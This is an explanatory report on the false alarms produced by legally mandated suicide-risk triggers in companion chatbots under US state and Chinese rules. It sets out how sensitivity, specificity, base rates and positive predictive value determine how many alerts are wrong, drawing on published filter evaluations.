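# False positives in legally required risk-detection triggers and how people respond to them

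## What a mandated trigger is and how its errors are counted

A mandated trigger is a legal duty to take a set action once a person or software detects a defined sign of risk. Teachers and doctors in many countries, for example, have long had to report suspected child abuse. Since late 2025, laws in the United States and China have placed such duties on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that keep up a continuing, human-like relationship with a user. The sign that most concerns lawmakers is talk of suicide or self-harm. Every trigger makes errors. It sometimes fires when nothing is wrong (a false positive, or false alarm) and sometimes fails to fire when something is (a false negative, or miss). Some people also change what they say once they find out that the trigger exists.

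Suppose a man in New York tells a companion chatbot that everyone would be better off without him. He may be planning to kill himself, or he may have had a terrible day or be trying out a song lyric. The software has only that sentence and whatever it has kept from earlier chats to judge by. State law requires the company that runs it to have a response ready.

That duty has five parts. The sign is what the trigger is meant to detect, here an expression of suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life). The detector is the person, questionnaire or classifier that determines whether the sign is present. The threshold is the level of estimated risk at which the operator must act, and the action is what the operator must do. The recipient is whoever gets the resulting message, which could be the man himself, his mother or the police. Two laws that look nearly identical in a news summary can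 differ a lot in these parts.

### New York and California, read closely

New York's rule is a single sentence in section 1701 of the General Business Law. It prohibits anyone from providing an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" at "detecting and addressing" a user's suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The protocol must include detection and a notification that, "upon detection," refers the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline or a crisis text line.

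The sign is an expression of suicidal ideation or self-harm. The operator chooses the detector. A keyword list, a trained classifier, the chatbot itself or human reviewers might each count as a reasonable effort, and section 1701 does not rank them or set a threshold. Because the duty to notify begins "upon detection," the operator's detector determines the threshold, and an engineer can change it without changing the written protocol. The action is a referral, meaning a message that directs the user to outside help. The recipient is the user, and the operator does not have to notify anyone else.

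The section sets no standard of proof, so it is unclear whether software that puts the chance of real suicidal thinking at one in fifty, or even one in two, has "detected" anything. It also sets no acceptable rate of false positives or missed cases. After the referral, the operator does not have to ask whether the man called, and it does not have to continue or stop the conversation. The word "addressing" may require more than a phone number, and the list of required elements is expressly not exhaustive, but the section spells out only detection and notification.

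The law took effect on November 5, 2025. According to Mitrani, in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, only the attorney general has express power to enforce it, with civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day. The penalties go into a new suicide prevention fund.

California's SB 243 followed within weeks. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it in October 2025, and it has applied since January 1, 2026. Its central provision, in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), bars an operator from letting its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the production of suicidal or self-harm content. The referral requirement is part of that protocol, even though it responds to what users say and the protocol is meant to control what the chatbot says.

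The wording of the trigger also differs, since New York requires a referral upon detection, while California requires one "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm." Read strictly, California's duty arises whether or not the software detects the expression, so an operator whose detector missed the man's message has failed in its duty to him, however carefully it built the detector. On a more lenient reading, the operator only has to maintain a protocol, and one missed message does not show that it lacked one. New York's text is easier to comply with here, because a reasonable effort can still miss a message. The difference could matter quite a lot to an operator deciding how sensitive to make its software.

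California also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that the statute defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation." A questionnaire that researchers validated on clinic patients is evidence-based in an ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether it remains so when software infers the answers from a chat about a breakup. The same analysis notes that, to detect suicidal ideation, an operator may have to monitor everyone's conversations, draw inferences about their mental health and keep records of both. This can conflict with the operator's privacy obligations even if the detector makes no errors.

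From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referral notices they issued in the preceding calendar year and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal ideation. The reports may not include personal information, and the office will post the data online. The count covers notices rather than people, so a user who sets off the trigger ten times adds ten to it. Operators do not have to report how many notices went to people in danger, how many people in danger got no notice, or what anyone did after reading one. An earlier draft of the bill would have required third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

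Private plaintiffs enforce California's law. A person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Neither state penalizes unnecessary referrals, which gives operators a reason to set the threshold low.

### The laws that came after

Other states quickly copied the basic design. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists eleven states with chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. A Hawaii bill was awaiting the governor's signature. (MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the total as twelve but names only eleven.) All eleven laws require some protocol for referring users to crisis resources, but they differ in which signs trigger it. Connecticut and Rhode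 Island include expressions of harm to others or imminent violence, while Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. The same remark about skipping meals could therefore trigger a duty in Washington but not in Oregon.

Several of these laws do not yet apply. As of December 2026, the duties in New York and under California's SB 243 are in force. Oregon's begin on January 1, 2027 and Nebraska's on July 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The news site AlgeriaTech reports that Washington's also begin on January 1, 2027.

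Washington requires an operator's protocol to use "reasonable methods" to identify suicidal expressions and to provide "automated or human-mediated responses" that refer the user to help, in the wording that Mayer Brown (2026) quotes, so software alone is enough. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that both states require operators to publish their protocols and yearly referral numbers, and that minors can be referred to a youth peer support line. Oregon comes closest to addressing what happens after the referral. According to AlgeriaTech, operators there must disclose how clinical best practice shapes the conversation when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the notice, though an operator with a poor approach could still comply by describing it. Oregon also lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation.

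California then passed a second law, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Most of its duties start on July 1, 2027. They protect children, but an operator that does not determine each user's age must apply them to everyone. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain what an operator must do once it judges a threat of suicide or self-harm to be credible and imminent. It has to tell a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a direct route to 988 or a similar crisis line.

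An operator can comply without ever contacting a parent, so long as it gives the child a direct route to the crisis line. But Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported on the day of the signing that operators would have to alert parents. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, called for notice to a connected parent within 12 hours of the child's account showing a "substantial risk" of harm. Legislators later raised the threshold to a credible and imminent threat and made the parental alert optional. A teenager who has thought about dying for a year but has no plan would plausibly have met the old threshold and would probably fall short of the new one.

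Adam's Law also brings back the independent audit that SB 243 lost. Auditors will check whether operators comply with the law's child-safety duties, and the attorney general can demand a copy of the report for cause, though it stays confidential. Public prosecutors can sue, and so can a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, according to the official digest on the CalMatters (2026) bill page. Digests of earlier versions included punitive damages for families, but the final digest doesn't.

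The most detailed trigger in any of these texts is in a California bill, AB 1988, which specifies details that the enacted laws leave out. *Companion Chatbots* (2026), by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, analyzed the version of April 14, 2026, when the bill was still in an Assembly committee. The chatbot would have to detect a "credible crisis expression," a statement that reasonably indicates intent or desire to harm oneself or others, using "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone." After the first such expression, it would warn the user and display the 988 details. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop conversing until a human moderator had read the exchange in context, chosen a course of action and documented the reasons. (The previous version required a fixed 20-minute pause and no moderator.) Even this bill sets no tolerated error rate, but it would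 make operators record every credible crisis expression they detect and every pause, which is more than SB 243 requires.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bill S9051-B, would ban a list of companion features for minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It would leave section 1701 unchanged and add no duty to detect anything or alert anyone.

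### China's duty to contact someone else

China's rules on human-like AI services go further than any of the American ones. Five agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them in April, and they took effect on July 15, 2026. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and manner of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service bots or study aids.

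Article 13 has two tiers (City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). If a provider finds that a user is going through extreme mood swings, it must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of an extreme situation that threatens life or health, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies if the user has suffered, or is about to suffer, major financial loss. Article 12 makes this possible by having providers collect these contact details when users register.

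The outcome for the man from New York would be different under these rules. If the provider judged his sentence to be a clear sign of risk, it would contact somebody he knows that night, even though he is an adult. The rules set no threshold other than the word "clearly". The article calls for providers to protect users' privacy while they identify risks, but it does not specify how much of the conversation the contact may learn.

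An earlier draft was stricter in one respect, requiring a human "manual takeover of the conversation" once a user clearly brought up self-harm, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported. Carnegie called this striking and logistically complicated, and relayed legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final Article 13 has no takeover clause. The draft also required only minors and the elderly to name a guardian or emergency contact, whereas Article 12 applies to users in general, so the duty to involve family or friends now covers everyone. Daum's objection may apply just as strongly when the person who suddenly appears is a family member.

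The fines are small for a large company. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to RMB 200,000 (about $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and results in harm. The authorities can also order a provider to shut the service down, which is presumably the stronger deterrent. Providers must also file safety assessments before launch and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessments must cover how the provider identifies and handles users in extreme situations.

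### The ladder of actions

The possible actions can be ranked by how many people learn what the user said. Mistakes are harder to undo when more people learn it. A man can scroll past a hotline number he did not need, but a mistaken phone call to his mother can't be taken back.

| Action | Who learns of the disclosure | Legal duty | Company policy or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-line notice | No one beyond the service | New York, California and the other US states with chatbot laws | |
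| Calming reply that encourages seeking help | No one beyond the service | China | |
| Pause in the conversation | No one beyond the service | None | AB 1988 would require it after a second detection |
| Human review | The operator's staff | None (Washington permits it) | AB 1988 would require it before a pause ends |
| Alert to a parent, guardian or emergency contact | Family or friends | China, for users of any age; California from July 2027, for minors, as one of two options | Meta, since July 2026 |
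| Report to the police | The authorities | None in the laws above | AB 1988 would require a policy on it |

Meta does more than American law requires. On July 16, 2026, it introduced alerts that tell parents when their teenagers discuss self-harm with its AI (Moon, 2026, *Meta Will Alert Parents Is Their Teens Discuss Self Harm*). Newsom had not yet signed Adam's Law, and even that law will let an operator choose the crisis line instead. Meta can therefore set and change its own threshold for the alerts, or drop them altogether, without breaking any of the American duties described here. California's annual count covers only crisis referrals, so it won't show how often these voluntary alerts are wrong.

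Operators have even more discretion over police reports. None of the provisions above requires a chatbot operator to call the police about a suicidal user. AB 1988 would require operators to publish a policy on notifying "appropriate contacts or authorities," but would let them decide what that policy is.

### Counting the errors

Suppose somebody knew for certain in which of 1,000 conversations the user was having suicidal thoughts. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

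| | Suicidal thoughts present | Suicidal thoughts absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Trigger does not fire | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of conversations in which the condition is present, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, 810 out of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, 80 out of 170, or about 47%.

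Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse because both have the 80 true positives as their numerator. Sensitivity is the share of users in danger whom the company caught, which is what a bereaved parent wants to know. A parent who has just received an alert wants the PPV, the probability that a child is in danger given an alert. In the table, sensitivity is 80% and PPV is 47% for the same detector on the same day.

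"False positive rate" causes similar confusion. In statistics it means the share of non-cases that get flagged, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Many people take it to mean the share of alarms that are false, here 90 out of 170, or 53%. A company could advertise the 10% and a critic could complain of the 53%, and both would be correct. Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either, because this detector gets 890 of the 1,000 conversations right, or 89%, while one that never fired would get 900 right.

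Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the operator lowers it, so that the detector now catches 90 of the 100 true cases but also flags 180 of the 900 others. Sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity falls to 80%, and PPV drops to a third (90 out of 270). The detector now finds ten more people in danger but raises ninety more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends heavily on the action that follows a flag. Finding ten more people might justify ninety needless hotline notices but not ninety needless calls to emergency contacts.

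None of the laws above sets a figure for sensitivity, specificity or PPV. The number that California will collect from 2027 corresponds to the 170 in the top row, which combines true and false alarms. To split it into 80 true and 90 false alarms, somebody would first have to decide whether the column should count passing suicidal thoughts, a plan, or an attempt in the following weeks, and then find out which users met that definition.

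## What counts as a false alarm

Whether an alert is a false alarm depends on what it is meant to detect. It could be meant to detect that the user has written about suicide, is in distress now, or will attempt suicide within a stated time, such as the next 30 days.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has been thinking about killing herself. She means it and is distressed, but she does not attempt suicide in the next 30 days. The same alert about her is a true positive if the target is suicidal statements or distress, and a false positive if the target is an attempt within 30 days.

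Lawmakers haven't agreed on what a detector should detect. The referral duties in New York and California depend largely on a user's words, California's duty to measure suicidal ideation concerns a state of mind, and Adam's Law concerns what a child is about to do. A company with teenage users in California could therefore correctly calculate three different false positive rates for the same detector.

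Researchers differ in the same way. In *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) treated the expression of suicidal thoughts as a test for later suicide and set out to measure its sensitivity, specificity and PPV. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) had a psychiatrist grade 516 posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum, on a four-level severity scale. They warn that what they measured is "not suicide risk," because they don't know what happened to any of the posters.

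### Six users who make no attempt

The users below are invented, and the answers assume that somebody knows all the facts about them.

| User | Words about suicide? | In distress now? | Attempt within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist drafts a scene in which a character dies by suicide | Yes | No | No |
| A nurse asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous | Arguably | No | No |
| A student jokes that an exam made him want to kill himself | Yes | Perhaps | No |
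| A widow writes that she would rather not wake up tomorrow | Arguably | Yes | No |
| A man describes an attempt ten years ago and his recovery | Yes | No | No |
| A woman has thought about suicide for years and never acts on it | Yes | Yes | No |

A detector that flagged all six would have a PPV of zero if it were meant to detect attempts. It would be correct on at least four of the six if it were meant to detect words, and on two or three if it were meant to detect distress.

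The example of the novelist shows why a text's content and its author's state need separate labels. Krishnan and colleagues point out that some datasets grade how harmful a text is while others grade how much danger its author is in, and that people call both "suicide content detection." A graphic scene could score high for harm even if its author is well. Clinicians who label posts by the author's risk usually set such material aside. Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians label only the poster's own experiences in *CRADLE Bench*, a test set of 600 posts, and ignore general statements and stories about other people. This works when the clinician can tell whose experience a post describes. But a novelist can also be suicidal, and a clinician can't determine that from the scene alone.

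The nurse's question can be dangerous or routine, depending on who asks it. OpenAI's moderation software gives a text separate scores for self-harm, intent and instructions. Krishnan and colleagues found that the instructions score barely distinguished mild posts from severe ones. The posts came from a crisis forum, not from hospital staff, so this is weak evidence about nurses, but it suggests that a score for what someone wants to know is a poor guide to how that person feels.

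Jokes are hard to judge, even for people who have practiced. Annotators for *FigSIM* (2026), a dataset of suicide memes, completed pilot rounds and a calibration batch, but their agreement on severity was still only 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The widow's message is what clinicians call passive ideation. Byun and colleagues put "I wish I were dead" in this category and reserve active ideation for explicit intent, a method or preparation. Both are ideation, so California's law would probably require a referral for her. Krishnan and colleagues sorted posts into four levels, and every software method they tried did worst on the level that includes passive ideation. When they converted OpenAI's moderation scores into these levels, 21 of the 54 posts at that level were placed in the top one, for attempts and acute crises. They suspect that text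 alone can't separate passive ideation from general distress.

A man who mentions a past suicide attempt but has since recovered would get the highest risk rating under some schemes. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), for example, defines its top level, "Attempt," by explicit mentions of past suicidal acts. Byun and colleagues handle his case better because their clinicians mark each crisis as ongoing or past.

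It seems perverse to call the woman who has thought about suicide for years a false alarm if the alert leads to an offer of counseling, since she could use the help whether or not she ever makes an attempt. But if the alert sends police to her door tonight, the likelihood of an attempt tonight matters a great deal, and the alert is a mistake. What a detector should predict therefore depends on the action it triggers, and a single false positive rate doesn't mean much for a detector that can trigger several actions.

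What counts as a false alarm also depends on whether the operator is counting messages, conversations or people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The second figure covers a broader range of signs and counts messages instead of users, so the two figures aren't interchangeable. OpenAI has also described warning signs that are subtle or spread over many messages. The student's joke could therefore count as a false alarm if a reviewer reads it alone, but as a true alarm if the reviewer reads it after forty other messages.

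### The Florida arrest

An arrest may not settle whether an alert was right, as a case in Florida shows. On September 26, 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring sent the messages to human reviewers, who reported them to law enforcement, and that deputies arrested her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary."

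Anthropic's report was voluntary. The company's privacy policy allows it to share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, but does not require it to. The case also concerned violence against others, so it is not an example of the suicide triggers described earlier.

According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, the reviewers judged the user's threat credible, and she now faces a second-degree felony charge under a Florida statute. *Felony or free speech* (McArthur, 2022) examines the statute's use against at least two dozen children in the same county since 2020. The statute covers anyone who sends a written threat to kill or injure "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person." On that wording, the offense lies in the written threat, so even a conviction would not show that she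 meant to carry it out.

The diary remark doesn't show that she didn't, either. Some people write plans in their diaries, and others write about things they would never do. Deputies arrested her before anything happened, so nobody can observe what she would have done otherwise. The same problem affects any trigger that leads to forceful action, because if the action works, a true alarm looks just like a false one.

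### Wrong about the past, partly right about the future

Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, looked at what later happened to people whom a model had wrongly flagged. They used a 1992 survey in which 11,369 Norwegian adolescents from 67 schools answered a long questionnaire about their families, schooling, personality, substance use and mental health. Of the 10,832 who said whether they had ever attempted suicide, 913 (8.4%) said they had.

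Haghish and colleagues trained a model on 70% of these students to identify past attempters from their other answers, then tested it on the remaining 30%. False positives were students the model classed as past attempters but who had reported no attempt. In 1994, 8,018 students took part again, though 593 skipped the question on attempts, and 156 reported an attempt for the first time. The researchers compared the false positives with the true negatives, the students the model had correctly not flagged.

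At a specificity of 60%, the false positives were 2.96 times as likely as the true negatives to report a first suicide attempt. At a specificity of 97.5%, they were 7.22 times as likely. The lower confidence limits were 1.74 and 3.06, so the raised risk looks real, but its size is quite uncertain. As the threshold rose, the false positives' depression, anxiety, loneliness and suicidal thoughts also became more like those of people who had already attempted suicide.

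Haghish and colleagues argue that many of these false positives are really "true alarms." Depression and loneliness tend to last, so a student who resembles suicide attempters at 15 may well attempt suicide by 17. On this view, evaluators should count finding such students in the model's favor, and schools should include them in suicide prevention. The argument holds only if the model is accurate, draws on causes that persist, and uses a high threshold.

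The 1994 follow-up question also covered attempts at any point in a student's life. A student who hid an attempt in 1992 and admitted it in 1994 would count as a new attempter, although the model had been right about that student from the start. If this happened often, the ratios overstate how well the model's errors predicted new attempts.

A ratio also doesn't show how many of the false positives later made an attempt. The paper doesn't report this share and leaves estimating it to future research. If, for example, 2% of the true negatives later made a first attempt, a risk 7.22 times as high would mean that about 14% of the false positives did too. The other 86% would not, even though they belong to a high-risk group.

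Whether the other 86% count as "true alarms" depends on what happens to them. A conversation with a school counselor seems reasonable at that level of risk, and many of them would probably welcome it. A police visit or an involuntary psychiatric evaluation is much harder to defend, because it can itself do harm. Raised risk is also a very easy standard to meet, because any detector that predicts attempts better than chance will flag people whose average risk is higher than that of the people it doesn't flag. An operator that counted everyone at raised risk as a true alarm could report almost no false positives.

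We can also infer little about the novelist from the Norwegian result. The model had each student's answers on dozens of lasting circumstances, whereas a chatbot's detector may have only one paragraph of fiction. An alert triggered by a word in a story doesn't meet the first of the three conditions, and there is no reason to expect the people it wrongly flags to be at similar risk.

### When clinicians disagree

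One way to avoid choosing a target is to ask clinicians whether the chatbot responded well, and to count an alarm as false if they thought the response was unnecessary. But clinicians often disagree about this. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations, and they agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports this as disagreement of up to 29%. That isn't an error rate for detecting suicide risk, because the clinicians were judging the chatbot's answer, not whether the user was in danger. But 71% agreement is weaker than it sounds, since two people choosing at random between two equally likely answers would agree half the time.

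Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found worse agreement. After a 90-minute calibration session, three psychiatrists each rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales. Agreement on the individual scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a measure where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Responses about suicide and self-harm were among the most contested. One psychiatrist gave 332 responses a 2 for boundaries because they didn't remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, so averaging their scores would produce a standard that neither of them holds.

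Clinicians agree more in some settings. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, and their agreement was 0.77 after correction for chance. The simulated users had preset levels of risk, which may have made the cases clearer.

Agreement about the users themselves varies just as widely. Three psychiatrists applied the same written scale to 20 of the posts in Krishnan and colleagues' study and never differed by more than one level. A single psychiatrist labeled the other 496. Annotators for *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* had an agreement score of only 0.56 on 2,499 posts. Byun and colleagues had an expert recheck 131 of their 600 test posts because the clinicians' labels differed from the answers of two AI models. The recheck could not catch mistakes that the clinicians and both models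 shared.

A published false positive rate therefore measures how often a filter disagrees with the people who wrote the labels, on material they chose. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter built by the health company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages. Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on the labels (0.99), and the filter's specificity was 99.2%. But 91% of the crisis messages were explicit, and the non-crisis messages covered topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results, with no examples of novelists or people joking about exams.

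They then tried the filter on 794 messages from a dataset made by NVIDIA. Two clinicians first reviewed the existing labels and changed 55, 26 from safe to unsafe and 29 from unsafe to safe. Specificity was 85.9%, or about 56 false alarms. Under the original labels, the same alerts would have included between about 46 and 82 false alarms.

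## Why most alarms are false when the danger is rare

About half the messages in each test of the Verily filter described a crisis, compared with perhaps one in 2,000 in ordinary chat. A filter whose alarms were nearly always right in the test can therefore raise nearly all false alarms in use, even if its error rates for crisis and non-crisis messages stay the same.

### From sensitivity and specificity to PPV

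Suppose a detector checks N conversations, and the condition is present in a share p of them (the base rate). There are N × p true cases, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. There are N × (1 − p) non-cases, and it flags a share of them equal to 1 minus its specificity. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the PPV, and N cancels out:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [(sensitivity × p) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

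For the hypothetical detector in the earlier example, with a base rate of 10%, the formula gives a PPV of 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, which matches the earlier count. If the base rate falls to 1% and nothing else changes, PPV falls to 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%.

The calculation is easier with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that the condition is present by the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). For the invented detector, this is 80% ÷ 10%, or 8. At a base rate of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9 before an alarm and 8 to 9 after it, which is again a probability of 47%. The likelihood ratio depends mainly on the detector, but the base rate depends on who uses the service and what they talk about. A vendor therefore can't give a PPV for its software without knowing whose messages it will scan.

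### The Verily filter outside its test

Nelson and colleagues tested the filter on simulated messages written by language models. The 900 crisis messages covered suicide, self-harm, abuse, neglect, psychosis, eating disorders, substance misuse, violence toward others, and some combinations of these. The filter is a language model with clinical instructions that first checks whether a message shows a crisis and then classifies the type. It missed 9 crisis messages (sensitivity 0.990) and raised 7 false alarms (specificity 0.992), so 99.2% of its alarms in the test were true.

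Now suppose only 2% of messages are crises. Out of 100,000 messages, 2,000 are crises and the filter flags 1,980 of them. It also flags 0.8% of the other 98,000, which is 784. The PPV is 1,980 out of 2,764, or about 72%.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that base rate, most alarms are false. If the filter judged each of 100,000 users once, it would correctly flag about 149 of the 150 who show these signs and wrongly flag about 799 others, so about 16% of its flags would be correct (its positive predictive value, or PPV).

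On the messages from NVIDIA's dataset, which Verily had not written, the filter had a sensitivity of 0.982 and a specificity of 0.859. At those rates, it would correctly flag 147 users and wrongly flag about 14,000, so about one alarm in 97 would be true.

| Base rate | PPV, using results on Verily's messages | PPV, using results on NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|
| About 50%, as in the tests | 99% | 88% |
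| 2% | 72% | 12% |
| 1% | 56% | 7% |
| 0.15% | 16% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 6% | 0.3% |

Nelson and colleagues published projections for base rates from 0.5% to 5%, and the last two rows apply the same formula to lower ones.

As a rule of thumb, if a detector catches nearly every true case, more than half of its alarms are false once the base rate drops below its false positive rate. The Verily filter's false positive rate was 0.8% on its own messages, so most of its alarms would be false at base rates below about 0.8%. For half of its alarms to be true at a base rate of 0.15%, it would need a specificity of about 99.85%.

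At a base rate of 0.15%, catching every true case would raise PPV by only about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it from 16% to 27%. PPV therefore depends mainly on specificity, but the specificity estimate rests on only seven false alarms among 900 non-crisis messages. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.984 to 0.996, which corresponds to a PPV of about 9% to 27%. A test of this size can show that a filter is good, but not whether most of its alarms would be true in a population where crises are this rare.

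The comparison with two general-purpose filters shows the same thing. On Verily's messages, OpenAI's moderation software caught only 42% of the crises but raised just one false alarm, while NVIDIA's filter caught 76% and raised 220 false alarms. At a base rate of 2%, the projected PPV was 90% for OpenAI's software, 72% for Verily's and 6% for NVIDIA's. OpenAI's software had the most reliable alarms even though it missed more than half the crises, but one false alarm is far too few to estimate its specificity precisely.

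The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the two general filters, because they were not built to detect everything Verily counted as a crisis. OpenAI's filter caught 10% of the messages about neglect, but 68% of those about suicide and 70% of those about self-harm. On NVIDIA's dataset, Verily's filter still missed only 7 crises, while NVIDIA's missed 37 and OpenAI's missed 47. But the three filters didn't differ significantly in specificity on that dataset, and at a base rate of 2% they all had projected PPVs between 12% and 15%. NVIDIA had used messages from the dataset to train its filter, which may have improved that filter's result.

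Verily funded the study, and eight of the nine authors report working for the company and owning equity in it. Those eight include the two clinicians who labeled the company's messages. This is a reason to give more weight to the NVIDIA figures, which are also less flattering, though it doesn't make the other results wrong. The study tested each message without the earlier conversation that a chatbot would have. Nelson and colleagues conclude that false alarms at low base rates rule out fully autonomous use and that a person should check the alerts.

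### A check on real conversations

Counting alarms in real use can make the formula's result easier to believe. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) counted alarms for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. A language model judged each conversation four times and flagged it if at least three runs found possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the model's judgments.

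The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 of the 600, a base rate of 1%. The model had flagged all 6 and 5 others. Its specificity was 99.2%, the same as the Verily filter achieved on its own messages, and its PPV was 6 out of 11, or 55%. At a 1% base rate, the formula gives the Verily filter a PPV of 56%. The close match is partly luck, because one more false alarm would have lowered Ash's PPV to 50%. Ash's sensitivity is even less certain, because six cases are compatible with a true value as low as 54%.

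The same audit gives a rough idea of how much a lower threshold increases false positives. In a sample of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, Stamatis and colleagues sent clinicians every conversation that at least one of the four runs had flagged, unless Ash's own safety classifier had already caught it. Of the 276 conversations the clinicians reviewed, 231 (84%) contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In December, when the threshold was three runs, 33 of 68 (49%) contained none, though the months may have differed in other ways. Among the 318 September conversations that only one or two runs had flagged, the clinicians found no at-risk user who had gone without crisis resources.

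Ash attracts people who want to talk about their mental health, so 1% is probably well above the rate for a general chatbot that people also use for homework and recipes.

### Where the 0.15% comes from

OpenAI published the 0.15% estimate in October 2025. Earlier that month it had announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and ABC7's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) multiplied the two figures to get about 1.2 million people a week. If a filter judged each of the 800 million users once a week and performed as Verily's did on Verily's own messages, it would correctly flag nearly all of the 1.2 million and wrongly flag about 6.4 million others. If it performed as Verily's did on NVIDIA's messages, it would wrongly flag about 113 million. Any company would raise the threshold long before it got that many alarms, which would make the filter miss more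 people.

OpenAI seems not to have updated the estimate. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) calls such cases uncommon but gives no rate. Figures from elsewhere may not be comparable, because "mental health conversation" can cover very different things. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, an August 2026 paper by McBain and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* proposes counting crisis exchanges separately from requests for clinical help and from broader emotional use. A researcher who counts them all together could easily report a base rate many times too high for a suicide trigger.

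The 0.15% figure itself comes from some kind of detector, and rare conditions are hard to count for the same reason they are hard to flag. If OpenAI's measurement wrongly counted one in every 1,000 unaffected users, those errors would come to about 0.1% of all users, or two-thirds of the reported 0.15%, unless the company corrected for them. OpenAI doesn't give the error rate behind its estimate, but it warns that the figure may "change materially" and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect. A footnote to the same post gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

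### Messages, conversations and users

The Verily filter judges single messages, so strictly speaking the right base rate is per message, not per user. OpenAI estimates that rate at 0.05%, which would give the filter a PPV of about 6% based on its performance on Verily's messages and 0.3% based on its performance on NVIDIA's.

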